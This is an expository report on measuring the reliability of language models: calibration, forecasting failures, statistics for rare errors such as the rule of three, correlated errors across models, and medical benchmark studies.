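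The clinic sets the threshold at 90%. The informative model answers 800 cases with 16 errors and hands over the rest, so the error rate among its answers falls from 10% to 2%. The flat model answers everything and makes all 100 errors, although its calibration is perfect. The overconfident model also answers everything, but it does as well as the informative model once the clinic raises the threshold to 97%. Anyone with enough past cases can correct poor calibration in this way. No threshold helps with the flat model, because its scores contain no information about which answers are wrong.

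Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1. The flat model scores 0.5, the same as guessing at random, and the other two score 0.86.

Selective prediction has drawbacks even when discrimination is good. The informative model would have got 116 of the 200 cases it hands over right, so staff do work they could have left to the model. The 16 errors that remain carry 98% confidence, and a busy supervisor is least likely to check those. If commonsense errors are mostly this confident, the threshold removes other errors and leaves the commonsense ones in place. There is some reason to fear this, since both the Claude model that Jo tested on the car wash question and GPT-6.2 Astra tended to repeat the same errors from run to run.

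*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) describes one way a model's uncertainty stops tracking its errors. In the study, 11 open models wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. A model's uncertainty, measured by how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next words, jumps when the model makes its first false claim. The uncertainty then halves almost at once, because a fluent continuation is easy to predict once the false claim is in the text. For example, a biography that names the wrong university can go on to name that university's professors with little uncertainty. A stronger model reading the same text continues to disagree for several times as long.

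False claims tend to follow other false claims. In the smallest model of the Qwen3 family, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, a well-known detector that samples several answers from the model and measures how much they differ in meaning. On average, its signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, though the later ones were nearly four times as common.

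Chakrabarti calls this kind of failure "invisible to the model itself", which seems too strong, because the signal is weaker but still present. The comparison is also between two groups of false claims, so it does not establish how well the detector separates false claims from true ones. The title could also mislead, because the largest Qwen3 model was much more accurate overall than the smallest. On one set of questions, the checker could support 75% of the largest model's claims, compared with 37% of the smallest's. The decline within each answer did get worse with size. The rate of false claims started at 63% in the smallest model and rose by about a seventh by the end, whereas in the largest it started at 11% and more than doubled. The larger model's opening sentences were therefore a poorer guide to the rest of the answer, which matters to anyone who checks the first few claims and then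 trusts the remainder.

All 11 models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and ran with thinking switched off. Chakrabarti did not test dialogue, reasoning or answers based on supplied documents, so the study does not show whether the leading models of late 2026 are confident when they miss a hidden constraint. When Chakrabarti used a stronger model's disagreement to steer the weaker model's choice of words, false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74%. The method requires running the stronger model alongside the weaker one, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a practical fix. But it indicates that an outside observer can provide information about coming errors that the model's own uncertainty does not.

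### Forecasts from outside the model

The most developed outside method comes from a group led by Lexin Zhou, who also led the 2024 study of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, forecast whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model has seen it. The method has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each question on 18 demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern general abilities, such as logical reasoning or identifying relevant information. Five concern areas of knowledge, and the last two record how unusual the question is and how much material it involves. A further score records how hard it is to guess the answer.
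2. The researchers put 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks to the model whose failures they want to forecast.
3. They train a separate program, called an assessor, on the results. It learns which combinations of demands go with failure, and gives a probability of success for any new question that has been through the first step.

Five people rated a sample of questions to check GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

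The ratings explain some results that look contradictory. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 answered 90.5% of the questions in GSM8K but 13.3% of those in the hard version of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5, meaning it would solve about half of the questions at that level. A typical GSM8K question requires only level 2, whereas the OlymMATH questions require around 4 and sometimes 5 on several scales.

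Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors on questions of a familiar kind, then on tasks that they had left out of the training data, and finally on whole benchmarks that they had left out. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, also give results for each of the 15 models:

| | Familiar kinds of question | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
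| Discrimination, average | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Discrimination, o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Calibration error, average | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual success rate. Two other assessors, which used the text of the questions instead of the rated demands, lost more discrimination on new benchmarks, falling to 0.69 and 0.48. The lower score is no better than chance.

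In the clinic's 1,000 cases, the informative model had a discrimination of 0.86 and handed over 84 of its 100 errors, along with 116 right answers. An assessor with a discrimination of 0.71 that also sorted the cases into two groups and handed over 116 right answers would catch only about 55 of the errors and let the other 45 through.

Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the method, says in its article *ADeLe* that the method is about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, "even on tasks that are unfamiliar". That figure appears to be the discrimination score on familiar kinds of question, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. Both scores were lower on new benchmarks. A discrimination score is also different from the share of forecasts that come true.

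The assessors lost the most accuracy on reasoning models such as o1, which is a problem because the leading models now all reason before they answer. In the 2025 version, Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the 20 benchmarks leave out many combinations of demands and contain too few questions hard enough to make strong models fail. A broader set of questions might restore the accuracy of the forecasts, but nobody has shown that it does. The version in Nature reports the same average scores as the earlier one, and the project's page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, describes the same 16,108 questions. The 15 models date from early 2025 or before.

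The method may well miss the car wash error. None of the 20 benchmarks is built around hidden constraints, and their questions cover only a narrow range of difficulty in spatial and physical reasoning. If the rater overlooked the need to bring the car, it would give the question low ratings on nearly everything, and the assessor would predict success. GPT-4o, which does the rating, did poorly on BrainBench, so it might well overlook that need.

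A cruder forecast, of which types of question tend to cause errors, may work better here. Li and colleagues found that errors cluster in errands where something has to be present at the destination, so a developer can add extra checks to errands of that type without knowing which ones the model will get wrong. But this forecast covers only a known type of error, and critics can fairly ask about the types that nobody has found yet.

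### Whether newer models are more predictable

Predictability matters more when a model acts as an agent, which means that it uses tools to carry out a task, such as searching the web or issuing a refund. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them separately from accuracy:

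| Dimension | What it covers | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, steps and cost | Little better |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models already cope with faults and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Better calibration; mixed results for discrimination |
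| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | Fewer violations |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with five rewordings, with faults in the tools and with altered data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

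The formula for consistency of outcome is short. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall consistency is the average over all tasks. An agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five has p = 0.6, if approval is correct, and a consistency of only 0.04. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Five out of five give 1, and so do none out of five, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Five runs are not many, and chance raises the score somewhat. An agent that succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin would average 0.2 instead of 0.

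Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. If an agent always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, testers can find the tasks it fails and avoid assigning them to it. This doesn't work for an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task, because it is equally likely to fail on any of them.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal, but the overall score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise score well. Outcome consistency remained low across all the models, and smaller models often equalled or beat larger ones, perhaps because a larger model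 has more ways to attempt a task. The agents usually chose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Many coped well when a tool failed but did worse when someone merely rephrased the instruction, which agrees with what Dong and colleagues found.

The calibration of agents' confidence improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. A company could therefore rely on a recent agent's estimate of how often it will succeed at tasks like those in GAIA, but the estimate would be much less help in deciding which results to check. Discrimination may have failed to improve on GAIA because better models no longer make the errors that were easy to recognise. More accurate agents also leave fewer failures from which to estimate discrimination, which may have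 affected the results.

Faulty benchmarks can distort these measures too. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that correctly solves a task and is confident in its answer looks overconfident. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent. The study also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. None of the models that led SimpleBench in September 2026 was among the 15 tested, so the latest agents may be more reliable than these results indicate.

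Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be studied separately from capability, because two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways until accuracy reaches 100%. They accept that a perfect model would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully state 100% confidence every time. But they say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

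The objection is stronger than this reply implies, at least for consistency. An agent's average accuracy sets a minimum for its consistency, and the agent is at that minimum when it is equally likely to succeed on every task. The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.92 at 98%. Harder benchmarks also don't matter to a company whose agent does one fixed job. If accuracy on that job approaches 100%, consistency must approach 1.

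Discrimination has no such minimum. A model that is right 98% of the time and always states 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated and highly consistent, but its stated confidence does not help identify the 20 errors it makes in 1,000 cases. Those errors might be harmless on a travel site but intolerable in a pharmacy. Greater accuracy would make them rarer but no easier to catch. Rabanser and colleagues therefore hold systems that act alone to a higher standard than assistants whose work a person reviews, though the 2024 study of human checkers shows that reviewers miss some errors.

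### How much of the premise survives

The evidence best supports the claim that users cannot foresee individual failures. Models failed even on easy questions, small changes in wording turned right answers into wrong ones, and people accepted many wrong answers they could have rejected. The evidence partly supports the claim that a model's confidence does not reveal its failures. Newer models are better at stating how often they are right than at indicating which answers are wrong, and no experiment described here measured confidence on questions with hidden constraints, where a warning would be most useful.

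Outside methods can sometimes forecast a model's failures. Assessors separated likely successes from likely failures well on familiar kinds of question and moderately well on new benchmarks. They forecast failure rates even better, with an average calibration error of 4 percentage points on benchmarks they had never seen. The case for measuring depends on predicting rates in this way, as insurers do for house fires.

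A forecasting error of 4 percentage points is small for a company estimating how many staff it needs to handle the cases its model gets wrong, but too large for a hospital that can accept only one serious error in 10,000 cases. The forecast could not distinguish that rate from one 400 times higher. Uses like the hospital's require measuring the failure rate directly, with enough tests to reveal rare errors.

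## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of tests

The case for measuring depends on testers being able to find out how often a model fails. When failures are rare, most tests reveal none, so a hospital that can accept only one serious error in 10,000 cases needs to know what it can infer about the error rate when testing finds no serious errors.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability

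(1 − p)^n

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row is about 5%, and higher rates make it smaller. A tester who sees 300 straight passes can therefore rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, the chance of n straight passes at failure rate p is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

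Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. A surgeon who has had no complications in 60 operations can rule out only complication rates above 5%.

The hospital therefore needs 30,000 tests without a failure. Running them is easy, because many copies of a model can work at once, but someone has to decide whether each answer is right. If an expert takes five minutes per answer, the work grows quickly:

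| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Expert time for marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 hours |

These numbers are minimums. If the model fails once, the hospital needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim. A model that just meets the target will almost certainly not pass. Even a model ten times better than required, with one failure in 100,000 cases, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests.

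Aviation has a much stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The target is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They consider it unreasonable that the official target excludes software faults.

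### Why engineers do not rely on testing alone

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to measure very low failure rates without impractical amounts of testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

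They also asked whether a tester could repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because early repairs remove the common faults, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

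Butler and Finelli describe an exception, a system that receives only one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. A language model that advises on a few hundred patients a day is closer to this than to an autopilot, which handles ten or more inputs a second. But their calculation leaves out the time needed to find out whether each answer is correct, which for medical or legal advice is far longer than the test itself.

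Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. They derive that if someone knows only that a system has run for some period without failing, they should expect an even chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. Other evidence can justify more confidence, but it has to be strong. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours without a failure can claim an even chance of a million more only if they more or less believed that before testing.

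The best-known application is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires around 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a similar claim about injuries would need only a few million miles without one. Driverless fleets in commercial service have since driven far more than the 1.3 million test miles available to Kalra and Paddock.

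Engineers who build critical systems therefore combine testing with other evidence. They keep designs simple, change as little as possible between versions, and sometimes prove mathematically that a program matches its specification. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers begin with an explicit claim about what the system will do and under which conditions, since no system is dependable in every respect. For driverless cars, RAND's suggestions include simulators and accelerated tests, according to Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*.

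Little of this carries over to a language model itself. It has billions of adjustable numbers, nobody can write a full specification of common sense for a proof to use, and a new version may differ from the old one everywhere. The approach works better for the system around the model. Suppose a model proposes a dangerous dose in one case in 1,000, and a separate program rejects any dose above a fixed limit. It is feasible to run enough tests to measure a failure rate of one in 1,000, and a programmer can check that the program enforces the limit for every possible dose. Together, the tests and the check can support a stronger claim about overdoses than any feasible number of tests of the model alone. That claim doesn't cover doses that are within the limit but wrong for the patient.

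### Tests that do not match real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample from the system's operational profile. Suppose a model that gives health advice fails on one routine request in 10,000, but on one in 50 requests with a hidden constraint, such as a patient who cannot swallow tablets. The testers expect hidden constraints to be rare, and they turn out to be ten times as common:

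| Kind of request | Number in 30,000 tests | Failures | Number in 30,000 real requests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 29,700 | 3 | 27,000 | 3 |
| With a hidden constraint | 300 | 6 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Total | 30,000 | 9 | 30,000 | 63 |

In the table, the same model fails seven times as often in use as it did in testing. Testers who recorded the type of each request can correct the failure total once they know the mix of requests in actual use. The correction will be rough, because six failures are too few to estimate the failure rate for hidden constraints precisely. The true total could be anywhere from about 25 to 130 failures. If the tests included no requests with hidden constraints, testers could not make this correction.

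This problem is older than language models. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. The assessors that Zhou and colleagues trained are an attempt at such a conversion, but they aren't precise enough for rare failures. The mix of questions a language model receives also changes as people learn what it can do. Users who have had good answers to simple questions start to ask harder ones.

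A language model's conditions of use include the documents and software around it. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to real harm. Given only the question, the models chose a harmful option 12.0% of the time on average. Adding a short explanation written by a clinician lowered the rate to 2.6%, and including one distracting sentence in that explanation raised it to 3.5%.

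The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so no real system should be expected to match the 2.6% rate. Passages that software retrieved from a radiology reference site lowered the rate only to 9.6%. These conditions accounted for 45% of the variation in harmful errors, and model family accounted for 8%. If a hospital tests a model with one set of reference documents and then connects it to another, that change may therefore matter more than the choice of model.

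### Repeating a question is not the same as asking a new one

Asking a model 100 questions 300 times each gives 30,000 runs but only 100 independent draws from the operational profile. If every run succeeds, the model is very probably safe on those 100 questions. By the rule of three, though, it could still fail every time on up to 3% of cases in that profile. Rewording each question 300 times instead of repeating it helps a little, but the versions share most of what makes the question easy or hard.

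Repeated runs of the same question help show how often a model fails on it. A single run cannot distinguish a question that the model always gets right from one that it gets wrong one time in ten. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran prompts about safety and security many times each. Four models that looked similar after three runs or fewer had substantially different failure rates when run more times. In a preliminary experiment with 100 runs per prompt, the failure rate was 5.5% at the setting with the least randomness in word choice and 7.6% at the highest setting tested, so reducing the randomness did not remove the failures. Rabanser and colleagues' five runs per task could reveal inconsistent agents but not rare failures.

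A good test plan needs many different cases to show how widespread failures are, and repeated runs of each case to show whether a failure is constant or occasional. When the total number of runs is fixed, testing new cases usually gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate than repeating old ones, because each new case also samples the model's randomness.

### A system that keeps changing

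Test results describe the version that was tested. After a repair, earlier successes count only if the repair did not create a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident of this except to run the program for a long time again. They were writing about programs in which programmers could see which lines had changed, whereas retraining a language model can affect any of its answers. In one small example, GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5 on SimpleBench. Changing the surrounding prompt can matter as much, as it did in Jo's experiments.

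Repeating the same 30,000 tests on each new version takes little work if the correct answers are on file. But the results become less informative once the questions or similar ones enter the training data, or once the developer starts using the scores to choose between versions. A hospital can avoid this problem by staying on one version, although it then misses the improvements that the case for incidental failures depends on.

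Could a developer's good record stand in for new tests? Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If n earlier products all met the target and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, this comes to 11/12, or about 92%. An 8% chance that the new model misses its target is too high for most critical uses, and even that figure depends on the favorable assumptions that the new model resembles the earlier ones and that each of those actually met the target.

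### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Ordinary tests record only whether an answer was right or wrong, so they miss cases where a model answered safely but came close to answering dangerously. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures that have not yet happened. The paper's researchers are mostly at Anthropic.

For each test question, evaluators can estimate the probability that the model gives a particular bad answer. They can run the question many times or, with less computation, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of that answer. They then measure how the highest probability grows with the number of questions, and extrapolate to larger numbers of questions.

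Suppose the worst question in a typical 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the bad answer, and the worst in a typical 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance of the bad answer on the worst question |
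|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no failures. The actual method takes logarithms of the ten highest probabilities twice, then fits a straight line to the results. Its justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. According to this theory, the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few standard patterns.

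Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single worst question, across tests of several sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error for these forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample.

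A forecast within a factor of ten is coarse, but it can distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, which 900 tests without a failure cannot do. The method has limits that matter for commonsense errors. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and drew the small and large samples from the same source, so the method does not account for a shift in the operational profile. It also relies on near misses. If a model is almost certain to answer ordinary questions safely but always fails on one unusual kind, a sample without that kind will contain no warning. The car wash question, which some models got wrong every time, looks closer to this case than to a gradual rise in risk. Testers also cannot list every wrong answer to an open-ended question in advance, whereas they could name a key ingredient of a poison gas.

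### Errors that models share

If one model cannot be shown to be reliable enough, a natural remedy is to use several and let them vote. Engineers tried this long ago with ordinary software, and the programs did not fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are simply difficult, so one version's failure makes another's failure on the same input more likely, even if their programmers never spoke to each other.

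Copies of one language model are an extreme case because they have the same weaknesses. Voting among their answers removes only the errors that vary from run to run. Wind and colleagues had eight models answer each radiology question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and took each model's most common answer. When the models saw only the question, voting reduced the rate of harmful errors from 9.4% to 9.1%.

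Different models also make the same mistakes. Wind and colleagues formed four teams of three models each. On average, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when given only the question, and on 6.5% when also given retrieved passages. The worst result, 9.0%, came from a team of large, capable models. If three models with the average error rate of all 34 had failed independently, all three would have been wrong on about 2% of questions, and would have chosen the same wrong option even less often. Voting was also slightly less accurate on average than the team's best single member.

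The failures were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the 34 models chose a harmful option, and on two of them every model was wrong. A reviewer who takes agreement among models as a sign of safety would be most reassured on these questions. A faulty answer key can also produce unanimous errors, though a second radiologist independently repeated the labelling of harmful options.

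Tests in law gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not reliably identify which models were right.

Correlated errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on large collections of benchmark results and found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend. Accurate models get few sound questions wrong, so faulty keys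 account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the damage. They consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The second term matters most when errors are rare. If each model errs on one claim in 1,000 and the errors are unrelated, both err on one claim in a million. With a correlation of 0.3, both err on about one in 3,300. A company that multiplied the two error rates together would underestimate how often both models err by a factor of about 300.

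A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, at least for the open models and simple claims that Gorbett and colleagues tested. They measured error correlations in 15 models, using classifiers that read each model's internal state. With one type of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Choosing a second model from a different company is therefore a weak safeguard. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

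Shared errors also make it less reliable to have one language model mark another's answers. If the two make the same mistakes, the marker will pass some of the failures the test is meant to count, and the measured failure rate will be too low. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no answer key. They ask a model about two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check misses any model that is consistently wrong. For example, a model that recommends walking to the car wash and advises against driving is wrong but consistent, so two models that both do this would pass.

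### How human errors differ

People share errors too. Humans wrote Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, and many human respondents chose to walk when asked Wunderlich's car wash question. But doctors differ in training, experience and tiredness, so a case that one misses may be obvious to another.

Suppose that 1,000 clinics each see one patient with the same unusual condition. If each doctor independently has a 5% chance of missing it, about 50 patients will go undiagnosed, and rarely fewer than 35 or more than 65. If all the clinics instead use one model, with a 5% chance that it always misses the condition and a 95% chance that it never does, the expected number is still 50, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. The average failure rate doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone planning for the worst case.

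A mistake that occurs in 1,000 clinics at once is easier to notice than 50 scattered ones, if somebody compares the records. One repair can also reach every clinic the same day, which is faster than anyone could correct 1,000 doctors. But the repair produces a new version whose other failure rates nobody has measured yet.

### Which failure rates tests can establish

If the task is narrow, the model version is fixed and the mix of cases is known, testers can establish failure rates down to about 1 in 1,000 with a few weeks of expert marking. Establishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 this way takes one expert more than a year. When a program can check the answers, as it can for arithmetic or for whether a cited court case exists, testers may be able to establish even a rate of 1 in a million. Tests before deployment cannot establish a rate that low for medical judgement or open-ended advice, and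 forecasts from near misses can only suggest roughly what the rate is.

In open-ended use, if nobody knows what people will ask, testers cannot draw a representative sample of questions. Even 30,000 successes would then show only that the model can handle questions someone thought of. The same limit applies to deliberate attacks, because an attacker will look for cases that the sample missed.

This supports the critics where a task requires the reliability of an aircraft's controls and there is no independent safeguard against the model's errors. It supports them less where people now fail often. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk because surgeons are known to make errors. If a human specialist misses 5% of cases and a model misses 2%, a test of about a thousand representative cases can show that the model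 is better, though it can't rule out a rare error that would harm every patient of one kind.

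## Medical benchmarks and randomised studies

Researchers have compared language models with people more directly in medicine than in any other high-stakes field. Much of the early evidence came from examinations. MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exams, has a pass mark of about 60%, and leading models now answer more than 90% of its questions correctly. Critics suspect that models succeed partly because the questions are familiar. A model that has read thousands of exam questions may connect anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) with bleeding in the brain, and give that answer without checking whether it fits the patient. Several groups have therefore altered exam questions, or written new ones, so that the familiar answer is wrong.

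### Exam questions without the familiar answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed 68 in which this was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions of those 68, reasoning step by step. All six were less accurate on the altered version. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for o3-mini, the two reasoning models, by 38 for Llama-3.3-70B, and by between 26 and 37 for the other three.

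Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which reasons through the problem should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. That seems too strict, because a test-taker only has to find the best option on an ordinary question, but must be sure that every other option is wrong to choose "None of the other answers". Doctors would probably lose marks too, though the study didn't test any. But the extra difficulty can't explain the whole drop. One of the models without a reasoning mode matched DeepSeek-R1's 93% on the original questions, then lost 34 points on the altered ones, where DeepSeek-R1 lost 9. The two models seemed to know the same amount of medicine, but one depended much more on the familiar answer.

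Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, repeated the test on newer models with 100 MedQA questions. The table sets the results beside three from 2025:

| Model | Tested | Ordinary questions | Right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2025 | 81% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 93% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 92% | 82% |
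| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2026 | 96% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 96% | 94% |

The two tests are not quite comparable. Afrasyab's instructions told the models that the right answer might not be listed, which made the task easier. But Afrasyab counted the added option as the only right answer on all 100 questions, whereas the clinician in the earlier study confirmed only 68 out of 100. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore have been reasonable second choices.

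On 300 questions, the four newer models chose a wrong option 8 to 16% of the time, compared with 25 to 41% on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The drop on MedQA has probably shrunk since 2025, as the incidental reading predicts, but the MedMCQA result is a reason not to assume the weakness has gone.

### Questions that punish habit

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 new questions based on the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar method when the situation calls for another. In one, a patient who takes an anticoagulant has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. Another concerns a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring again on the forehead with a special cuff, a device that does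 not exist. In a third, GPT-4o overlooked the obvious first step of trying to wake a patient who seems unconscious.

These questions are the closest medical equivalent of the car wash question, since each contains a plain fact that rules out the usual answer. They also require little specialist knowledge. The researchers included a question only if at least two of three physicians on a panel thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

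Five physicians took the test and averaged 66%. The best models, all from 2024 or very early 2025, scored about 50% (52% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48% for o1). The physicians' lead was too large to be explained by chance, but at least three of the five were wrong on 20 of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those 20 and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions are sound, because ambiguous questions should produce inconsistent answers. But a wrong answer key could produce the same pattern. The researchers found no systematic flaw in the eight questions, though they were checking their own work.

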